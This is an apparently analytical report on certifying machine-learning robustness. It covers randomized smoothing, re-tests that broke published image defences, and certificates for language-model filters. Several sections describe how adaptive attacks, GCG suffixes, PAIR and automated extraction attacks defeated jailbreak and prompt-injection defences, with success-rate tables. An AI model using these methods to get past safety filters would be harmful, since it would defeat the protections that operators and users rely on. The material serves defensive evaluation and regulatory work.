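The theorem is exact, but the vote share used in it is an estimate. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, stresses that this kind of error rate describes the procedure over many uses and does not guarantee any single result. A tester who certifies 1,000 photographs should expect up to one radius to be too large.

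The stated 0.1% error rate also assumes one attempt per photograph. A developer who repeated the procedure on borderline photographs and reported only the best results would get false certificates more often than that. A regulator could prevent this by having the checker generate the noise.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the tester can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, by the same reasoning as for a clean test run. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

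### How small the certified changes are

The 49% figure applies to changes with an ℓ2 size below 127/255, or about 0.5. The ℓ2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, this limit lets an attacker change one value by 127 steps or 1,000 values by four steps each.

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The square root of this number is about 388, so an attacker who changes every value by the same amount can change each by at most 127/388, or about a third of one brightness step. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so an attacker who stays within the radius cannot change every value. They could change at most about 16,000 values, 11% of the total, by one step each.

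The typical threat model for images uses a different measure, ℓ∞, which caps the change to each value separately, here at four steps. Changing every value by the full four steps gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule for converting a certificate from one measure of change to another. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius of r covers changes to every value only up to r/√d each. They conclude that an attacker can get around a certificate by switching to a measure it covers poorly. An attacker can also rotate a photograph slightly or shift it sideways, which changes many pixel values but leaves the subject easy to recognise.

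The radius still rules out attacks that matter. Changes within it are usually too small for a human reviewer to notice. Cohen and colleagues also attacked an unsmoothed network of the same design, and it was much less robust than the smoothed classifier.

### What certification costs

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 photographs. At that speed, a single card would have needed about 64 days to certify the full validation set of 50,000.

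Everyday use takes less computation than certification because the program needs to find only the winning label, not a precise vote share. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied. The classifier then gives no answer instead of a wrong one, even though the change is within the certified radius. That may be harmless in a photo archive, but a car must still act when it cannot identify a road sign.

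Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise objects through heavy noise. With σ at 0.25, a typical noisy copy lies about 97 units from the original, almost 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. The classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly at this setting. To certify a radius of 3.0, the researchers had to raise σ to 1.0, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. Only 12% of images were both correctly labelled and certified at that radius.

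The largest improvement since then has come from removing noise from the copies before classifying them. Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, learn to remove noise from pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an existing diffusion model to clean the copies and an existing classifier to label them, without retraining either. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous record.

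The extra model makes each of the thousands of runs slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) compared how long several methods take to run on the same type of graphics card. One of these was DensePure, which cleans each copy in several small steps and can repeat the process to take a further vote. They also trained a single network to both clean and classify the copies.

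| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Correct, no attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion model plus classifier | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76% | 61% | 41% | 21% |
| DensePure, five repeats | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 78% | 65% | 38% | 18% |
| Single network, standard | 10,000 | 6 s | 77% | 63% | 45% | 27% |
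| Single network, deeper | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

Researchers choose the best noise level for each radius, so no single product would achieve a whole row of these results. A company has to pick one value of σ and accept either small radii or lower accuracy. The results also depend on the underlying classifier. Lei and colleagues used a different classifier with the diffusion method and got 61%, compared with 71% in the original work.

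Voráček's method also saves time by checking the count as it samples and stopping once the answer is clear, without raising the error rate. A fixed sample of 100,000 noisy copies is often wasteful, since ten may be enough to show that an image cannot qualify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Its method treats the network as approximately linear around each image and calculates much of the noise's effect directly. A checker would need to confirm that this approximation never makes the radius too large, which is unnecessary with the original theorem.

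### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The highest recent figures for ImageNet come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The diffusion model never removes the noise perfectly, and they noticed that the leftover errors can confuse the classifier, so they searched for the noise that would confuse it most after cleaning and trained it on the resulting images. Their system certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. At a radius of 0.5 it labelled 79% of unaltered images correctly, five percentage points more than it certified, compared with a gap of 18 points in 2019.

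These figures come from only 100 photographs. Given sampling error, the true value behind the 74% could be anywhere from about 65% to 82%. Lei and colleagues used 500 images, which narrows the uncertainty to about four points either way. A regulator setting a minimum certified accuracy would need a much larger sample than either group used.

Hedayatnia and colleagues' system has about 640 million parameters, most of them in the diffusion model. That is more than four times as many as VGG16, the largest network in the verification competition results above, and about 49,000 times as many as a single ACAS Xu network.

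*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes an alternative that avoids sampling by using networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. If such a network chooses between two labels by whether its score is above or below zero, and an input scores 0.8, no change to that input smaller than 0.8 can reverse the decision. One run of the network is enough to calculate the radius, and the result has no sampling error, although the rounding problems that affect exact verifiers can also arise.

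This property is hard to keep through many layers. If each of 32 layers could stretch a change by 10%, the guarantee would have to allow for a factor of 21, and the radius would shrink in proportion. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using operations that rotate or shift the data without stretching it. Their largest network, with two billion parameters, labelled only 41% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. It certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.0, far below the 51% and 64% that smoothing has reached. A developer also has to build the network this way from the start, whereas smoothing can use an existing one.

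### Does smoothing fail in high dimensions?

Several theorems suggest that smoothing has limited promise for large images. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) reviews these results and disputes the usual interpretation of them. Blum and colleagues showed that certifying large images can require so much noise that the classifier becomes useless. Kumar and colleagues found that, for certain kinds of noise, the largest possible certified radius shrinks as the number of values in the image, d, grows. In the ℓ∞ case it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so the largest radius for an ImageNet photograph is one-seventh of that for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

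In the example of four brightness steps per value, the required ℓ2 radius is 6.1. Since the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6. The standard deviation of the noise would then be larger than the whole range from black to full brightness, and the photograph would be almost unrecognisable.

The theorems have less effect on guarantees against changes of limited ℓ2 size. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which allows a larger σ and therefore a larger radius. The theorems are a problem mainly for a regulator who wants a guarantee against slight changes to every pixel at once.

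Ettedgui and colleagues argue that current certification methods are at fault, not smoothing itself. The standard certificate uses only the network's vote share under one kind of noise and assumes the worst about everything else. Their example uses noise spread evenly through a ball around the image. When an attacker moves the image, part of the new ball lies outside the old one, and the tester has to assume that every copy in that part gets the wrong label. In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the part outside can contain nearly all the copies. The certificate may then fail even if the network would label almost every copy correctly.

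They also tested real classifiers for this effect on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the winning label's share rose when they slightly increased the noise. They prove that this can happen only where the standard certificate understates the true robustness.

Their remedy is to test the network with several kinds of noise, while keeping the original noise for the vote itself. This would enlarge the certified radius without lowering accuracy, and with enough kinds of noise the certificate would come arbitrarily close to the true limit. However, their general proof requires a number of kinds that grows exponentially with the number of values in the image. Knowing something about the network's boundaries in advance can sharply reduce that number, but such knowledge is hard to obtain for a large network. Lei and colleagues and Hedayatnia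 and colleagues both still used the 2019 formula three years later, so the remedy has not yet replaced it in practice.

### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using these certificates as evidence of security. A certified radius shows how far an image is from the nearest one that gets a different label, but not whether its current label is right. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every image to the same class with a vote share of 75%. Every image would get a certificate, even though most of the labels would be wrong.

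The program also certifies the wrong label for an image that an attacker has already altered, if the altered image lies well inside the region for that label. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that one cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, had already used this weakness in an attack. Their method makes changes far larger than the certified radius that look like natural variations in light and shade. It searches for a change that makes the classifier consistently give the noisy copies the same wrong label, while penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in overall colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified that label with a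 large radius.

Whenever the smoothed classifier gave an answer for the original image, the attack found an alteration that fooled it. A stricter version, which changed all three colours equally, succeeded 98.5% of the time. The researchers then compared the average certified radius of genuine and altered images:

| Dataset | σ | Genuine images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
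| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii than the genuine ones. On ImageNet, their radii were only slightly larger at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the two higher levels. The attackers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for the ImageNet images, so a longer search might have found larger radii. A company could treat a small radius as a warning sign, but the radii of altered and genuine images overlap, and a strict threshold would reject many genuine photographs.

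The certificates are still true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee for the original swan photograph still holds, because the altered version lies outside the certified radius. But a system in use receives only one image and has no original to compare it with.

The timing of certification therefore matters to a regulator. Before a product goes on sale, testers can use photographs whose correct labels they know and count only those that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies. Cullen and colleagues' theorem does not undermine that figure, but it does undermine a product that displays a certificate beside each new answer as proof that the answer is right.

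Certified accuracy is a weaker guarantee when the attacker can choose the starting image. With the 2019 classifier, 51% of test photographs had no certificate at a radius of 0.5, either because the label was already wrong or because the vote was too close. An attacker who wants to get any forbidden picture past a filter can start with one that has no certificate. The certificate is more useful when the attacker must use a particular image, such as the sign at a given junction.

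### Secrecy and the word "guarantee"

Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate can help an attacker. If an image has a certified radius of 0.4, the attacker knows that no smaller change will work and can start searching at that distance. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

That advice conflicts with the principle that outsiders should be able to check a certificate. A regulator could publish the share of images certified and keep each image's radius confidential. But anyone who can run the model, including an attacker with a copy, can calculate the radii.

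Cullen and colleagues' broadest criticism concerns the language. A buyer who hears that a classifier has a "guarantee" against adversarial examples may reasonably conclude that it needs no other protection. They call the likely result "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Even a buyer who knows the radius may be unable to interpret it, because a radius of 2 might include every other image in one dataset and none in another.

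They offer no survey or experiment to show that buyers misunderstand certificates in this way, so the criticism is plausible but unproven. Still, a buyer would have to understand real technical limits, and few people outside the field know what an ℓ2 radius is.

Regulators have little experience to draw on. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as still at a low level of technological readiness and treat how organisations should use it as an open question. They note that the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework both call for organisations to monitor risks continuously. A small company might satisfy an auditor by recording its certificates. A larger one would have to decide how to handle images with a small certified radius or none, including whether a person should review them.

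### The case for a bounded guarantee

Cullen and colleagues accept that even a limited guarantee can improve security, but they fear that the promise of a guarantee will make developers complacent and draw attention away from other defences.

That is a good argument against careless labelling but a weaker one against the certificate itself, because a regulator can control what the label says. For the 2019 classifier, an accurate label would state that 49% of the test photographs were correctly classified and certified against any change with an ℓ2 size below 0.5, with a 0.1% chance of error for each photograph. It would also state that the guarantee does not cover rotations, stickers or larger changes. The label would disappoint many buyers but would not mislead them about what the tests showed.

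The certificate's main advantage, which it shares with a formal proof, is that no new attack inside the radius can overturn it. The 2019 certificates are as valid in 2026 as when researchers calculated them, provided that the network and the noise level have not changed.

If the developer retrains the network, the tester has to count the votes again. On one graphics card, a recount for 500 photographs would take about 15 hours with the original method, or 50 minutes with the fastest network of Lei and colleagues, which needs six seconds per image.

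## Published defences that failed under new attacks

A certified radius holds whatever attacks people invent later, but most published defences don't have one. Their designers test the defended model against attacks they know and report how often it still behaves correctly. Between 2018 and 2025, three groups of researchers re-tested 34 such defences with stronger attacks and defeated 32 of them, wholly or in part.

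### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They included all nine whose designers claimed success against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof, so they could not favour easy targets.

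Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect the network's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in the most damaging direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless. Some processed the image with steps whose output changes in abrupt jumps, and some added randomness. Others used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Standard attacks therefore failed to find images that would fool the network, although such images still existed.

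Athalye and colleagues attacked seven defended networks by approximating gradients that were missing and averaging those that were random. Six of the networks then labelled at most 9% of images correctly, although the changes to the images were no larger than the designers had said the networks could withstand. The seventh still labelled 55% correctly.

Some designers had overlooked warning signs in their own results. One team reported 80% accuracy against its strongest attack, which had full access to the network, but only 67% on images altered to fool a different network. Full access should make an attack at least as effective, so the team's strongest attack was not working properly. A new attack lowered accuracy to 30%. Another team, whose defence resized images at random, tested attacks against only a few fixed patterns of resizing and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible".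 Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

They also listed five signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradient. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is a mistake, because the signs do not appear every time a defence hides its gradient.

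### Thirteen defences that had faced tailored attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether the better tests had produced better defences.

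Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each based on a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. Every defence was much weaker than its designers had reported, and most were no more robust than a baseline network. The researchers contacted the designers of each defence before publishing. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

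Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that someone else had built for an earlier defence. Others had given their attack the wrong objective, so even a perfect search would not have produced a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. But no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be fully automated.

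### Twelve defences for language models

Testing got worse again when research moved on to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers of new defences tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs run with little compute.

Researchers re-tested twelve defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, while others trained the model on known attacks, used a separate filter to spot them, or relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The researchers' automated attacks proposed a text, scored the model's response and used the score to improve the next attempt.

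Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. The new attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

Seven of the defences can be added to different models. Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with their adaptive one in a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings:

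| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
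| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested on that model would have appeared perfect. Under the adaptive attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard gave GPT-5 Mini some protection, though about half of the attacks still succeeded. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the agent work, but the organisers did not tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison. The automated adaptive attack succeeded in 69% of them and the fixed attack in none. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

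Most individual attempts failed, however. Against MELON, which runs the model a second time to check for injected instructions, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. Participants still found 69 attacks that worked, so a regulator who saw only the success rate might overestimate MELON's strength. The title of the paper that introduced MELON calls it a "provable defense", so a regulator would also need to check exactly what a developer has proved.

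### How long the results stood

| Re-test | Defences defeated | Time from publication to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, February 2018 | 7 of 9 | Less than zero: the attacks came out before the conference met |
| Tramèr and colleagues, February 2020 | 13 of 13 | From a few weeks to about two years |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 12 of 12 | From about 3 months (Meta SecAlign, PIGuard) to 20 months (StruQ) |

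The first row depends on which date one uses for the attacks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses the date of their formal publication at another conference, three months after ICLR. But the attack paper was already online in February, before ICLR met in the spring.

These intervals measure how long it took someone to publish a better test, and the defences would probably have resisted a capable attacker for less time. The 2020 and 2025 attacks used known methods, so a skilled team could have defeated many of the defences on the day they came out. An expiry date on a certificate would help when attackers improve, but it would not fix evidence that was weak from the start, as it was for most of these defences.

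*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the pattern is continuing, with one exception. It describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checks each response before the user sees it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.02%, but that rule assumes the attacks were independent, and they were not. The result is still encouraging, though a program can check for a known secret more easily than for harmful advice in general.

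### A defence that lost only a few points

Adversarial training has a much better record. At each training step, a program alters images to fool the network, and the network then learns to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues weakened all of the nine defences from ICLR 2018 except the two that used this approach.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment for each defence. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. One attack does not use the network's gradient, so it can succeed even when a defence hides the gradient. They tested 49 networks, and all but one had a lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their designers had reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for thirteen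 networks, and more than thirty for eight of those.

The table below shows results for six of these networks, all tested on small images from CIFAR-10 with each colour value changed by up to about eight brightness steps. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy recorded on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, by April 2026.

| Network | Reported by its designers | AutoAttack, 2020 | Lowest known, April 2026 |
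|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training (2018) | 47.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | 56.4% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data (2019) | 62.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 60.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 58.6% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 52.4% | 18.5% | 7.4% |

The first three lost about three points each in 2020 and nothing since. Feature scattering and bilateral training are also forms of adversarial training, yet they lost 24 and 29 points, so the name of a method is not enough to judge its robustness. The likely explanation, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is that a network trained against a weak attack does not learn to resist a strong one. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences they defeated, scrambles the gradient. AutoAttack exposed most of its weakness,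 but a more persistent search lowered its accuracy further.

*RobustBench* (2020) set out the leaderboard's rules. AutoAttack is the standard test, but the organisers flag networks for which it may be unreliable and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. For example, an attack adapted to the second-placed network's design reduced its score from 75.3% under AutoAttack to 73.1%. The leading network labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly and 73.7% under attack. An undefended network falls from 94.8% to zero.

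Adversarial training is therefore a real but limited defence. Even the best network gets more than a quarter of the images wrong under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the networks on this leaderboard with undefended ones of the same or similar design and found that the defended networks were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the method also works poorly for very large models and does not carry over to other kinds of changes. It concludes that no current defence combines a proof, the ability to scale and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

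A proof shows that one network on the leaderboard labels at least 32.2% of the test images correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.6%. The true figure must lie between the two. However, the network labels only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly. For the original adversarially trained network, 44.0% is only an upper bound, because a better attack could still lower it. A large drop seems unlikely after eight years, but nobody can quantify how unlikely.

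### What makes a failed attack credible

A successful attack permanently proves that a defence has a weakness, but how much a failed attack shows depends on how capable the attacker was. If a regulator had certified Meta SecAlign in July 2025, an accurate certificate would have stated that one fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time. That statement would still have been true in October, when a different attack succeeded 96% of the time, but by then it would have been of little use to a buyer.

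A certificate based on testing would therefore need to describe the attackers as well as the result, and the regulator would need a way to withdraw it when an outsider demonstrates a successful attack. The researchers who ran the re-tests have also proposed conditions that would make such a demonstration less likely.

The developer should make a specific claim that others can test. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy when an attacker with full access makes changes of a stated size. Outsiders should also be able to attack the system. In 2018 only four of the nine defences had complete public code, but two years later Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the code for all thirteen defences they tested.

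Testers should design their attacks after the developer has finished the defence, and design new ones if the developer changes it. Carlini and colleagues warn against running existing attacks with their default settings, because other researchers tuned those settings for older defences. They also ask designers who have spent months on a defence to try just as hard to defeat it. It is difficult for designers to do this honestly, so a regulator has good reason to require independent testers. AutoAttack is a useful first test, and Croce and Hein themselves describe it as a minimum test.

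For language models, Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers and telling them how the defence works. They also checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated attacker may learn to fool the scoring program instead of defeating the defence. In one experiment, the attacker got high scores by repeating a phrase so many times that the model echoed it.

Testers can also check whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in a defended network and seeing whether the attack finds them. If it misses them, its failure against the real defence is little evidence of robustness. This check would have flagged eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. It puts into practice Kaur's suggestion that developers measure how often a red team detects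 a known weakness. According to the paper, readers have few ways to spot a flawed evaluation without examining the code. A regulator who receives only a developer's written test report would be in the same position as the peer reviewers who accepted these defences.

### Is an unlimited attacker a fair standard?

Critics can reasonably object that these conditions demand too much. Real attackers have limited time, money and skill, so a defence that stops most of them may be worth having even if a well-funded laboratory can defeat it. Testing laboratories apply a similar standard to safes, which they rate by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools.

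*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a version of this objection to the standard image test. It argues that changes of eight brightness steps make AutoAttack unrealistically strong, because even simple programs can detect the altered images almost every time. A company could therefore block them before they reached the classifier. But the detector would then be part of the defence, and an attacker could adapt to it as well. Researchers had already evaded ten such detectors by 2017.

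The researchers who re-tested these defences reject most assumptions that an attacker's computing power is limited. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on the computing power an attack requires, as it does in encryption, but only if current technology cannot supply that much. They do not count a defence as secure on this basis if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. However, they agree that filters are useful against unskilled attackers as part of a broader defence.

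A fixed budget is a sensible compromise for a regulator, since no test can include every possible attacker. A certificate could state that a team of a given size and skill, with full knowledge of the system's defences, failed to defeat it in a given number of hours. The comparison with safes is imperfect because a burglar has to open each safe separately, whereas one skilled attacker can publish a jailbreak that thousands of unskilled people then copy. The budget should therefore reflect the most capable attacker likely to share a method, rather than the typical user.

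Many of the defences from 2025 would have failed even a modest version of this test. In the simulated workplace, successful runs of the adaptive attack against defended models typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Spotlighting raised the typical number for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 14.

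## Certificates for language models

Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve language model defences, so a proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed would be very useful. Exact verification cannot yet provide one, because its tools work poorly even on transformers a tiny fraction of a chatbot's size. Researchers have instead tried to prove properties of a layer around the model, such as a filter that screens prompts or a vote over several responses. Like randomized smoothing, this approach can be applied to a model of any size.

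### Why text is harder than images

Randomized smoothing adds a little noise to every colour value in an image, but noise cannot be added to a word in the same way. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only add, remove or replace them. Certificates for text therefore cover attacks that change up to a set number of characters or tokens.

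The number of edits to a request is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Two extra letters turn "How can I legally buy a gun?" into a question about buying one illegally, while someone can rewrite every word of a request without changing its meaning. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that people who try to jailbreak a chatbot do not need to hide what they are doing, so the text they add can be longer than the request itself.

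"Harmful output" also has no exact definition. The safety properties of the aircraft networks were inequalities that a computer could check. For a chatbot, another program has to judge whether each response is harmful, and its mistakes limit the reliability of any certificate that depends on it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that several of these judges classify a response as a jailbreak when it only objects that the question is a series of unrelated words.

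Conversations add a further difficulty. Each response becomes part of the next input, and the attacker can read it before deciding what to write.

### Erase-and-check

The most common kind of automated attack in 2023 used a program to search for a meaningless string of characters that would make a model comply with a harmful request. The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Kumar and colleagues designed a defence, erase-and-check, that removes such strings before a safety filter checks the prompt.

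Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens and the attacker adds 20 more at the end. The program runs the filter on the whole prompt, removes the last token, runs the filter again, and repeats this until it has removed 20 tokens and only the original request is left. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the program blocks the prompt, whatever the 20 added tokens were.

An attacker who adds up to 20 tokens therefore cannot push the detection rate below the filter's rate on unaltered requests, so a tester can calculate the certificate without running any attacks. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, the rate was 100% on 120 prompts. By the formula for clean test runs, 120 successes show only that the filter misses fewer than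 about 2.5% of similar requests.

The guarantee depends on the filter recognising the plain request. If the attacker rewords the request so that the filter misses it, the filter will miss every shortened version too. The proof also covers only added tokens, not replaced ones.

A filter that flagged every prompt would get a perfect certificate, so a tester must also measure false alarms. Each extra check adds another chance of blocking a harmless prompt. When the program removed up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, it still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

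Adding tokens at the end is the easiest attack to cover, because the program needs only 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the program has to try every combination. On one graphics processor, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. Covering 20 scattered tokens in a 40-token prompt would take more than 600 billion checks.

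A regulator could still certify the narrow fact that this system detects 92% of the requests on a published list, even if an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of each. If the developer changed the filter, the tester could run the new one on the same list.

### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues noticed that GCG's strings are fragile. Changing a few of their characters at random often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten. SmoothLLM uses this weakness in four steps:

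1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. It runs every copy through the language model.
3. A judge program marks each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. It returns a response that agrees with the majority.

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. The probability of a safe response then depends on how many random copies have that many changes. If 80% do, a majority vote over ten copies, with ties counted as safe, returns a safe response 99.4% of the time. But because the vote favors the more common result, it can also make a safe response less likely. If only 40% of copies are safe, ten copies give a safe response 37% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

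SmoothLLM's certificate, unlike the image theorem of Cohen and colleagues, assumes most of what a regulator would want proved: that the model will stop complying after k changes to the prompt.

In tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It multiplies the computation needed for every response by the number of copies, typically up to 20. Scrambling the text also makes the model less accurate. On one benchmark of everyday reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when SmoothLLM changed 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies.

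Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs a gradient, which the vote does not provide, so they attacked a simplified version of the defence and then used the resulting attacks on the full version. These worked no better than ordinary attacks. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target complies. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

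### A certificate based on measured attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested SmoothLLM's assumption that attacks stop working entirely after k changes. On seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. For one kind of change, the curve they fitted to the results levels off at about 4%, so no value of k would satisfy the assumption.

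They replaced it with the weaker assumption that a copy with at least k changes to the attack string still produces a jailbreak with a probability of at most ε. In their main example, the attack string takes up 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. They set k at 6 and ε at 0.05, based on GCG's measured success rate against Llama 2. About 97.8% of copies will have six or more changes in the attack string, so at least 0.95 × 97.8%, or 93%, of copies should be safe. They suggested using ten copies to make the vote succeed 95% of the time, but by their formula two would be enough, and ten would succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

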